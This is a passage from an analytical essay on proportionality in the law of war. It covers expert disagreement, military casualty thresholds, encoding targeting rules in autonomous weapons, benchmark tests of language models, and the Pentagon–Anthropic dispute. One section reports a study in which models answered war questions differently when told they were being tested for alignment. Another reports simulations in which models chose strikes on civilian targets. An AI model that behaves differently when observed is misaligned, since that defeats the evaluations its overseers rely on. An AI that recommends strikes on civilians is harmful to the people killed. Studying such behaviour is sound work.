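A positivist first looks for the weights in the record. The Protocol protects civilians regardless of nationality and excludes the causes of the war, so it is hard to defend counting an enemy civilian as half or giving an attack extra weight because its cause is just. But the record contains no figure for how much soldiers' lives count and no ratio at which harm becomes excessive. An exclusive positivist thinks the law leaves those questions to the commander's judgment. An inclusive positivist can say that if states meant "excessive" as a moral test, the morally correct weights are already law.

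Dworkin would reach a similar result by looking for the principle that best explains the rules on attack as a whole, without asking what states meant. Those rules forbid killing civilians deliberately even to save a larger number of people, which suggests that killing is worse than failing to save. An interpreter who applied that idea to proportionality might give the six residents' deaths double weight and find the strike unlawful. A military lawyer could answer that the treaty treats side effects separately because states did not want to apply that idea to them.

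For McMahan, whether the strike is morally proportionate depends on which side is in the right. Saving the army's soldiers can help justify the six deaths if the army is defending itself against an invasion. If it is the invader, the soldiers it saves will go on to do more wrong, so the strike is morally excessive. He still would not make the legal rule depend on which side has the just cause.

Philosophers who think war needs its own rules would also give both armies the same weights, but they disagree about what the weights should be. Benbaji and Statman would have to ask what states could accept before knowing which would attack and which would have its towns bombed. States that feared for their conscripts might give soldiers' lives a high value, while states with crowded cities near their borders might not, so their agreement may not settle on a number. Dill and Shue would ask whether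 defeating the enemy's forces requires destroying the launcher. They wouldn't claim that any weighing gives the six residents what they are due.

By Haque's reasoning, the best weights are those that lead commanders to do the least wrong when applying them under pressure. A commander whose troops are under fire will tend to overestimate how many deaths a strike will prevent, which is a reason to require a clearer margin than eight against six.

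Almost everyone on this list keeps the justice of the cause out of the legal proportionality assessment, at least for now. They say much less about how many enemy civilians an army may kill to save one of its soldiers, which is what a commander most needs to know.

### What the experts answered

If training enables people to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, people with that training should give similar answers. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They asked 289 academics from eleven countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios.

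The researchers judged the answers on convergence (whether experts gave similar answers to the same case), sensitivity (whether answers responded to the factors that should matter) and robustness (how well people resisted biases). Officers and academics understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike the general public, did well on sensitivity. But neither group reached reasonable convergence.

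Criminal judges can have the same problem. They may all give a robber a longer sentence than a shoplifter, and still disagree by years about how long the robber should serve.

According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Americans and non-Americans also differed in how much they agreed among themselves, in both the academic and military groups. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that turns military value into a permitted number of deaths, but he concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

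These results count against the idea that the reasonable commander describes an existing professional consensus, but they are less clear about whether applying the rule takes moral judgment. Sulitzeanu-Kenan spoke of an "unspecified military value", and if the participants had to estimate how useful a strike would be, some of their disagreement may have been about forecasts. Two scenarios and officers from two armies are also a small basis for conclusions about the whole law.

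Even so, a rule gives poor guidance if one well-trained officer approves a strike that another would call a violation. It may still rule out the worst attacks and make commanders think about civilians at all. Three of the researchers concluded in *In Bello Proportionality* that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They proposed looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who decides. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, would instead focus on the procedures an army uses to estimate civilian harm before a strike and investigate it afterwards.

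Both proposals give up on finding the number, which may be wise. But a careless army and a conscientious one can follow the same procedure and still value the lives of the people in the building very differently.

### Thresholds

Armies try to make these judgments consistent by setting a numerical limit on expected civilian casualties. Defense Daily traces the American version to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. According to Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who was involved, Central Command held a conference some months later to set limits in advance, so that lawyers could no longer hold up a strike when the commander's estimate fell below the limit.

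Human Rights Watch reported that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise any strike estimated to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon, recalled in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* that planners could go ahead with a strike on Saddam Hussein that would kill up to twenty-nine people, but had to ask Rumsfeld or President Bush if it would kill thirty.

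The casualty threshold limited only the harm. Human Rights Watch counted fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that none killed the intended target and that four of them killed forty-two civilians. If the strikes were independent and each had even a one-in-ten chance of success, the probability of fifty failures in a row would have been about half of one per cent. The planners almost certainly expected more advantage than they had reason to, and the threshold did not correct that.

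American commanders later varied the number with the target. Gersten recalled a value of thirty for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains that zero meant a target the military could hit with no chance of killing civilians. Gersten said that when he asked for permission to go as high as fifteen, his superior told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100".

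The reported numbers for ordinary fighters were higher in Gaza. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a New York Times investigation published in December 2024. Immediately after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets even when a strike risked killing up to twenty civilians. It also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. From November 2023 the military halved the limit of twenty for low-level targets, though its rules remained far looser than before the war.

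+972 Magazine had published similar figures in April 2024, in a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The magazine's sources cited fifteen or twenty civilians for a junior operative and more than 100 for a senior commander.

In its reply to the New York Times, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) denied having given sweeping authority to endanger up to twenty civilians in each strike. It said that its thresholds determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that every commander must still assess the proportionality of each attack. It also denied ever authorising an attack on a lone Hamas commander that it expected to endanger more than 100 people. The IDF had already told the Guardian that it does not assess proportionality by category.

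The two accounts agree on more than they seem to. An order that lets a mid-ranking officer approve strikes expected to endanger up to twenty civilians is a rule about who may approve which strikes. The accounts disagree about whether officers weighed each strike within that limit or assumed that any such strike was proportionate. The text of the order doesn't show which they did.

The difference matters in law because a threshold for approval is a number of deaths, while the legal test compares deaths with an advantage. Under a threshold of twenty, a mid-ranking officer could approve the strike on the launcher. But six civilian deaths would plainly be excessive if the launcher had only one rocket left and could hit nothing but an empty field. Forty deaths might not be excessive if its rockets carried nerve gas and pointed at a crowded city, although the officer would have to ask a general.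 Lawyers who spoke to the Guardian made the same objection to reports of pre-authorised numbers. They said that armies must assess proportionality for each individual strike, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets*.

The estimate that an officer compares with the threshold may also be poor. According to the New York Times, the Israeli military often used a crude statistical model based mainly on mobile phone use. If thirty people normally live in a building and phone data suggest that four-fifths of the district's residents have left, such a model predicts six. The building might be empty, or it might hold fifty people who have moved in with relatives. An article in Just Security argues that relying on these estimates violates the duty to take precautions when the army could feasibly have gathered better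 intelligence. The IDF replied that it also used visual surveillance and careful timing where feasible. It added that the law requires commanders to use the information reasonably available to them, and that less is available during intensive fighting.

Thresholds can protect civilians even though they aren't the legal test. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to better outcomes for civilians. But the Pentagon said it had stopped using thresholds in 2018 because it did not find them "either effective or useful".

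The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a new number since. In 2022 it adopted a wider programme for reducing civilian harm, which included mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam reported in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. In August, Rose and Allam reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) that the programme could be partly restored. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. None of this shows how American commanders now decide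 what is excessive.

### What would settle it

A better experiment would give every participant the same forecast. Researchers could tell officers from many armies that a strike will kill six civilians and save six soldiers and two villagers, and ask whether it is lawful. They could then change only the nationality of the residents, or which side started the war. Afterwards they could show everyone the same manuals and court judgments and ask again. If the officers' answers converged, that would suggest these sources give more guidance on weighing civilian deaths against military advantage than they seem to. Any remaining disagreement would be about values.

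Forecasts need a different kind of evidence, namely records that compare the deaths an army predicted with the deaths it caused. Garlasco told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had not made that comparison in the more than twenty years he had worked on the subject. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has since scrapped a records database.

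Raz and Dworkin would both expect officers to disagree, so neither experiments nor records can decide between them, but a court case might help. Suppose a commander gave enemy civilians exactly the weight that most armies give them, and judges held his strike unlawful because that weight was too low. The judges would be treating the reasonable commander as a moral standard, as Hand treated the reasonable tug owner. An exclusive positivist could still say that the judges had made new law, but would then have to explain why it was fair to apply it to a strike that had already happened.

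## Writing targeting rules into software

A commander can wait until she is considering a particular strike to decide what "excessive" means in the proportionality rule, but a programmer who wants a weapon to apply the rule by itself has to define the word beforehand, even for strikes nobody has foreseen. Writing the targeting rules as a program is therefore a good way to find out how much of their content states have supplied and how much somebody would have to add.

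### The rules as a checklist

Suppose an army wants a drone to search a stretch of the front and attack enemy troops and vehicles without further orders. The drone's software might run the tests below on each possible target and hold fire as soon as one fails.

| Test | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Is the target inside the area and hours that the orders allow? | A fixed source |
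| Weapon | Has the state accepted a ban on this weapon or this use of it? | A fixed source |
| Protected places | Is the object on the no-strike list, or does it carry a protective emblem such as the red cross? | A fixed source |
| Objects | Does it contribute effectively to military action, and would destroying it now bring a definite advantage? | Classification under doubt |
| People | Is this a combatant, or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Classification under doubt |
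| Out of the fight | Is the person surrendering, unconscious or too badly hurt to fight? | Classification under doubt |
| Precautions | Has the army done everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm? | A judgment of value |
| Proportionality | Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | A judgment of value |

The program mostly has to look something up for tests that depend on a fixed source, though even these tests aren't quite mechanical. Snow can cover a red cross on a roof, and a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fires from its windows and ignores a warning to stop. A programmer can avoid the second problem by never letting the drone attack anything on the no-strike list, which makes the program stricter than the law.

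A program may have no way to determine a person's status, even when the question has an answer. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing to help the enemy, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities, but not if he is stealing for personal gain. The two thefts can look identical from the air. Better sensors wouldn't always help, because states disagree about what some signals mean. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

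Applying the rules requires value judgments even when the program has all the facts. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations", so someone must decide how much delay or danger to accept to protect civilians. Proportionality also requires a value judgment, because the verdict on the strike against the rocket launcher changed whenever the weights changed.

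### What a 90 per cent threshold means

Suppose the programmer sets the drone to fire at a person only when its software estimates at least a 90 per cent probability that he is a combatant. One natural way to set this threshold is to weigh the two possible mistakes by how likely each is and how bad it would be. Let *p* be the probability that he is a combatant, *K* the badness of killing a civilian by mistake, and *M* the badness of sparing a combatant by mistake. Correct decisions have a badness of zero.

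1. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *K*.
2. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*.
3. Firing costs less when (1 − *p*) × *K* is smaller than *p* × *M*, which means when *p* is greater than *K*/(*K* + *M*).
4. If that threshold is 0.9, then *K* = 0.9 × (*K* + *M*), so *K* = 9*M*.

By setting the threshold at 90 per cent, the programmer has treated wrongly killing a civilian as nine times as bad as sparing a combatant. A threshold of 80 per cent would make it four times as bad, 95 per cent nineteen times and 99 per cent ninety-nine times. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies the relative weight of the civilian's life by more than five, though it sounds like a small technical adjustment.

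The law contains no such ratio, and Article 50(1) does not specify how much doubt is necessary. Whoever sets the number therefore makes that choice, even if she picks 90 only because it worked well in testing.

Haque would object to deriving the threshold from the harm each mistake would do, since this is a reversed form of the Balancing Approach he rejects. The 90 per cent could instead express how much evidence his standard of reasonable belief requires, without weighing the harm of either mistake. That reading is coherent, but somebody still has to choose between 90 and 99. And if the harm does matter, a single threshold is hard to defend, because sparing a man who is asleep does much less harm than sparing one who is loading a mortar.

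The threshold also means little unless the software's probabilities are right. Suppose a sensor flags 95 of every 100 combatants and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 civilians. In a trench system where half the people are combatants, 95 per cent of those it flags will be combatants. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 combatants, it will flag 95 combatants and 495 civilians, so only 16 per cent of those it flags will be combatants. The drone can apply its threshold correctly only if someone has given it a rough estimate of how many civilians to expect, and a bad estimate could matter far more than the choice between a 90 and a 95 per cent threshold.

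The ICRC holds that the definitions of combatants and military objectives call for values-based assessments that "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula", and that no numerical value in a target profile could replace them. But any weapon that fires on some sensor readings and not others has a threshold, even if nobody wrote it down. The ICRC's position is therefore more convincing as a reason not to let machines classify people than as a claim that they could do so without a number. The ICRC does draw that conclusion, and finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

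### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to build such a checklist, working for the US Army Research Office. He described the design in a 2007 technical report and in the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The main part of the design was an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Other software proposed an attack, and the governor could block or change it before the weapon fired.

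Arkin gave the governor two sorts of constraint. Prohibitions came from the laws of war, and obligations to attack came from the rules of engagement for the mission. The checks ran roughly in this order:

1. Has a person authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and is there a military need for the attack?
2. Has the system identified the target with enough certainty?
3. Would the attack break any prohibition? If so, the governor refuses permission.
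4. Do the rules of engagement oblige the system to attack? If not, it holds fire.
5. Which weapon, aiming pattern and release point would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians? If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it holds fire.

In one of Arkin's examples, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it is permitted to attack. A hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor can search for a release point that keeps the blast away from the hospital, and a computer may well do this faster and better than a pilot. But the governor only applies a value judgment that people have to make in advance about how much harm to the residents and the taxi is acceptable in an attack on a convoy.

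A second component, the ethical adaptor, imitated guilt. If an attack did more damage than the system had predicted, a guilt value rose, and when it passed set limits the robot lost the use of some of its weapons. Unlike a fixed casualty threshold, this would restrain an army that repeatedly underestimated civilian harm.

Arkin assumed that the laws of war and the rules of engagement could stand in for ethics. He thought societies had already argued about right conduct in battle and written down what they agreed, so engineers didn't need to choose a moral theory. He also asked only that robots behave better than human soldiers. In a US Army survey from 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines in Iraq agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger, and since it has no life to protect, it can wait for better evidence before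 it shoots.

That is a serious argument, but Arkin tested the governor in simulation, where he could assume that other software had already identified the targets. McMahan also disputes the assumption about ethics. If the invading army had sent a drone with a perfect governor to the trench, the drone would have passed every check and killed the eleven men.

### From the governor to ASIMOV

Arkin has since moved away from treating the law as the whole of ethics. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose scoring a weapon with a number and optional letters. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, one means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean a percentage improvement on that minimum. The letters mark ethical abilities beyond the law: A for deliberately minimising civilian harm, B for honour, C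 for "Jus ad Bellum assurance", and D for helping a soldier with difficult choices.

One difficult choice is how to treat child soldiers, whom the law may allow a soldier to shoot in self-defence. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a similar case in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around his team's position with some goats, and the team realised she was scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A governor programmed only with the law and orders to attack enemy scouts would have had no rule to prevent the shooting.

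The scoring system is also a problem, because it is unclear what would make an attack 20 per cent more lawful than the minimum. Arkin and colleagues also summarise proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective needs, and a programmer who worked from that summary would encode a different rule from the one in the treaty. The treaty rule requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, so an attack can use the least force that would work and still be unlawful.

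Their work is part of a larger effort by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, which invited proposals in January 2024 in its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's web page, says the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it, and that it "is not developing autonomous systems or algorithms for autonomous systems". The programme is therefore designing a way to test weapons like Arkin's rather than a new governor.

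In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. The programme has two phases and lasts 24 months, according to Keller in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, so work that began with those awards should finish around the end of 2026. DARPA still describes the programme in the present tense on its page, and no finished benchmark seems to be public. The agency wants objective measurements, but a score for ethical difficulty depends on someone's view of which considerations matter and how much. If the seven teams scored the same mission differently, DARPA would need another standard to decide which was right.

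The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks this line of work starts from the wrong question. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) suggests asking whether present choices will lead to a more violent future instead of how to make instruments of violence legally compliant. A weapon could score perfectly in every simulation and still make governments more willing to go to war, and no test of individual strikes would detect that.

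### Can a program contain moral judgment?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a more fundamental objection to the governor. They argued that morality cannot be fully captured in a list of rules that someone without moral understanding could apply correctly in every situation. A program follows rules without moral understanding, so it will sometimes go wrong where a person with good judgment would not. They concluded that armies should not leave fighting to machines, because fighting a war well takes moral judgment.

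Scharre's story shows why this is plausible. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but then she would need an exception for a child who is about to set off a bomb, and perhaps an exception to that exception if the soldiers can move away. People who handle such cases well don't seem to do so by consulting a longer list of rules.

Arkin could reply that a weapon only has to apply the law, which people have already put into rules. This reply works for the no-strike list, but not for proportionality if judging what is "excessive" is itself a moral judgment, since applying the law would then still require moral judgment.

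Another reply is that many modern systems don't run on written rules. A neural network learns from examples, much as a child learns what is cruel without memorising a definition. The codification argument was about rules that a morally ignorant person could apply, and nobody could apply billions of numerical weights by hand. So even if morality can't be codified in that sense, a trained network might still give good answers.

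Even if this reply succeeds, the resulting system is harder to check. A programmer can find a mistake in a written rule by reading it, but she can check a network only by testing it, and the tests may not resemble the battlefield. Someone also has to label the training examples, and trained officers disagree widely about which strikes are excessive. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add that a system that keeps learning while in use almost certainly could not pass the tests armies require before fielding a weapon. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already illegal. Neither point rules out a network that stops learning before deployment.

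Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had a second argument, which applies even if machines learn to give the right answers. They compared an autonomous weapon to a racist who joins an army to kill people of a certain race, but shoots only legitimate targets. Neither kills for the right reasons, since the racist's reasons are bad and the machine has none. The philosopher Michael Robillard answered in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that a weapon which can't act for reasons isn't making a decision. The people who designed and deployed it make the decisions, and they can have good or bad reasons. This seems right about existing weapons. It also means that the programmer's own reasons matter when she makes choices about people she will never see.

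### Testing language models

Armed forces are most interested in using language models to suggest plans to commanders, a use that falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Even so, tests of these models are the best public evidence of how learned systems handle targeting rules.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 30 simulated crises with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model played six invented nations over fourteen turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions a turn from a menu of thirty, which included strikes on five kinds of military targets, five kinds of civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five kinds of "dual-use" targets, such as a railway station. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use strike an expected death toll based on three real attacks of the same kind.

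| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns of the crises to 27.7 in the late ones. LLaMA's higher share of simulations with a civilian strike is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps between GPT-4o and Gemini could be, as could all the differences between models in dual-use strikes.

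These results are alarming, since anyone can tell that bombing a refugee camp is wrong without a theory of proportionality. But six nations taking three actions in each of fourteen turns make 252 choices, so even LLaMA picked a civilian target less than 2 per cent of the time if it made all of them. The menu also labelled the civilian targets, so the models did not have to identify them, which is the hardest part of the task. A real airport might be a military objective one day and not the next. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the figures are better evidence that the level of risk depends on the model chosen than of how current models behave.

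*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, made recommendations that complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of the instances where a legal limit applied. The worst, a small model that could run on a laptop, did so in 31.0 per cent. Compressing that small model further, as an army might do to fit it into a drone, cut its compliance to 7.5 per cent. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total.

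Three experts in military law turned the proportionality rule into a fixed checklist for scoring, which three language models then applied. Those three language models were also among the nine being tested. A high score therefore means that a model agreed with these three experts, and other experts might have written a different checklist.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, and the models did worse on questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. One question describes a strike that would probably kill fifteen civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer repeats the rule that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers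 take feasible precautions, so a model can get full marks without judging whether fifteen deaths are too many.

A model may also reproduce a rule correctly without giving it the same weight each time. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked twenty models how willing they would be, on a scale of 0 to 100, to start a war. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, economic cost, and civilian and military deaths. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on seventeen models' answers without that sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on twelve models' answers once it was added. The experiment was about starting wars, not choosing targets, but it suggests that any exchange rate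 between lives and military advantage derived from a trained network may depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Who the rules bind

Drinkall avoids saying that the models broke the law. He quotes the Swiss international lawyer Marco Sassòli, who wrote that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". The ICRC takes the same view. Software can carry out technical tasks, but commanders must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that determination.

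If a drone attacks a bus full of civilians, the commander who switched it on may have misapplied Article 48, but the drone can't have, because the article isn't addressed to it, even if its software contains the rule. The ICRC argues that, for legal purposes, each attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which a person can make the assessment. A commander therefore can't meet her duty of precaution just by pointing to a feature such as automatic shutdown. If another weapon would let someone watch the strike and call it off, the law may require her to use that weapon instead.

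Sassòli's point does not by itself count against automation. He has also argued that autonomous weapons might have advantages, since a robot can't hate or panic. A commander may rely on a machine as she relies on a map, if she has good grounds to trust it for the task. The ICRC itself sees less risk in a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine than in one that attacks utility trucks borrowed by soldiers, because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks.

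In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose building this responsibility into software. Each AI system would have a registered link to an identified legal person, and other software would check the system's acts against legal clauses while it ran. That would help a court find out who was responsible for the drone, but the responsible person would still have to decide what number to enter for "excessive".

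### What each view implies for the code

Most of the philosophers and lawyers behind the five views were writing about people, so much of what their views imply for software has to be inferred.

A positivist would take the program's prohibitions from the rules the state has accepted, so the same drone might carry a slightly different list in a country that has joined Protocol I than in one that has not. The positivist also has to decide what the program should do when no rule covers a case. The Lotus principle suggests that the law leaves it free to fire, while the Martens Clause gives a reason to hold fire until a person has reviewed the case. Arkin's governor was more cautiously designed and fired only if it found both an obligation to attack and no prohibition. A positivist can approve of that as a sensible army order without thinking that the law requires it.

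An exclusive positivist would say that a programmer who sets the threshold at 90 per cent is using discretion the law has left open, while Dworkin would say that she is interpreting the law and may have got it wrong. The difference would matter if a court later held that the threshold was too low, because for Dworkin the weapon would have been unlawful from the day the army first used it. These are inferences, but Human Rights Watch and Mauri, who believe the law has a moral grounding, argue explicitly that the principles of humanity require a person to make the decision to kill, in which case no threshold would be high enough.

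McMahan's case for equal rules rests on soldiers' ignorance and on the risk of abuse. Whether it holds for machines is again a matter of inference, but part of it does not. Soldiers may be misled by their government's speeches, or refuse to surrender because they fear a murder trial, and neither applies to a drone. A programmer could in principle add a lock that let a drone attack enemy soldiers only in a just war. Arkin and colleagues come close to this with their letter for "Jus ad Bellum assurance", though they don't explain how a weapon would qualify for it.

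But a drone can't see from the air who started a war, so somebody would have to set the lock, and for German drones in September 1939 that person would have worked for Hitler. The rule would then depend on a few officials with better information and worse motives instead of millions of misinformed soldiers. McMahan's impartial court could control the lock instead, and could then stop an invader's drones without having to persuade any conscripts. But few governments would buy weapons that a court could switch off, and a government planning an invasion would build its own without the lock. So the case for equal rules seems to survive for machines, but it rests almost entirely on the risk of abuse rather than on the ignorance of those who do the shooting.

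The danger of abuse is even greater for civilians. McMahan's principles might permit killing the financier who pays for an invasion, and a machine with good records might identify him more reliably than a sniper could. But a program with a bad definition of "financier" could kill everyone who fits it, not just the one innocent person a sniper would kill by mistaking him for a financier.

Those who think war needs rules of its own disagree about machines. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, so a commander who sends a machine breaks the contract between soldiers. Benbaji and Statman's version of the contract need not rule out machines, because states could agree to include them if that left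 everyone better off. Dill and Shue's rules look easier to encode, since they depend on whether someone belongs to the enemy's forces, not on what he has done to deserve attack. Better sensors and records would weaken their claim that soldiers can't know who is liable, but not their claim that war harms people as members of groups.

On Haque's account, people should follow a rule when they would do less wrong by following it than by using their own judgment. Applied to software, this suggests that a commander should rely on a targeting program when she would make more wrongful attacks without it, which is close to Arkin's standard that machines should do better than soldiers. It also suggests that a machine's rules could sometimes be more detailed than a soldier's, because one of Haque's main reasons for giving soldiers simple rules is fear, which machines don't feel.

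Parry and Viehoff's objection applies here too. Doing better than a soldier alone isn't enough if the program would do better still as an adviser to a soldier who can refuse to fire. To find out whether it would, an army would have to compare the mistakes of the soldier, the program and the two together, in the kind of place where it means to fight. The language-model tests don't include that comparison.

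## Whether lawful use is enough

The targeting rules rarely require an attack, so a government can give up a lawful weapon, and a company can refuse to sell one, without breaking those rules. The dispute over limits stricter than the law is mostly about who should set them and whether others must respect them.

### Orders stricter than the law

Armed forces often set such limits. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on houses where civilians might be, including some strikes that the law would have allowed. In 2013 President Obama adopted a policy that allowed drone strikes outside active war zones only with near certainty that no civilian would die, a stricter standard than the proportionality rule.

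The reasons for these limits were strategic as well as moral. McChrystal thought that killing civilians turned Afghans against his forces, so a commander who cared only about winning could have given the same order. The limits also weren't permanent. President Trump replaced Obama's policy in 2017, and President Biden replaced Trump's in 2022.

American policy on autonomous weapons works in a similar way. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing, and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as those that defend a ship or base under an operator's supervision.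 The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

"Appropriate" is an evaluative term, like "excessive", and the directive sets no minimum level of judgment. A level that is appropriate for a weapon used against submarines may be far too low for one used against riflemen in a town. The 2023 text was still in force in February 2026, but it is an internal policy that a defense secretary can rewrite without asking Congress.

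The Pentagon therefore accepts that some lawful uses of force are unacceptable. It objects to letting a supplier decide which ones.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, was already negotiating over how the military could use it. In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues report that Claude was then the only AI model on several of the Pentagon's classified systems, where staff used it for analysis, planning and intelligence. They also mention an allegation that American forces used it in the January raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

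Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. It would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons, which fire with no human involvement, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon called these conditions unrealistic and threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The designation would cause trouble for any defence contractor that relied on Claude. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel the company to drop its conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

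On 26 February Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation, which the Pentagon made formal in March. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).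 The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier. Neither court had to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful, let alone whether it would be right to use them.

### What each side can claim

| Part of the argument | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets unsupervised | Military missions are too varied for a supplier to rule out whole categories of use in advance |
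| Legal | Surveillance law has not caught up with what AI can do | Existing law already governs military operations, and interpreting it is the state's job |
| Moral | The law is a minimum, and a supplier is partly responsible for what it knowingly helps others do | Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about war, but they can't remove a company's managers |

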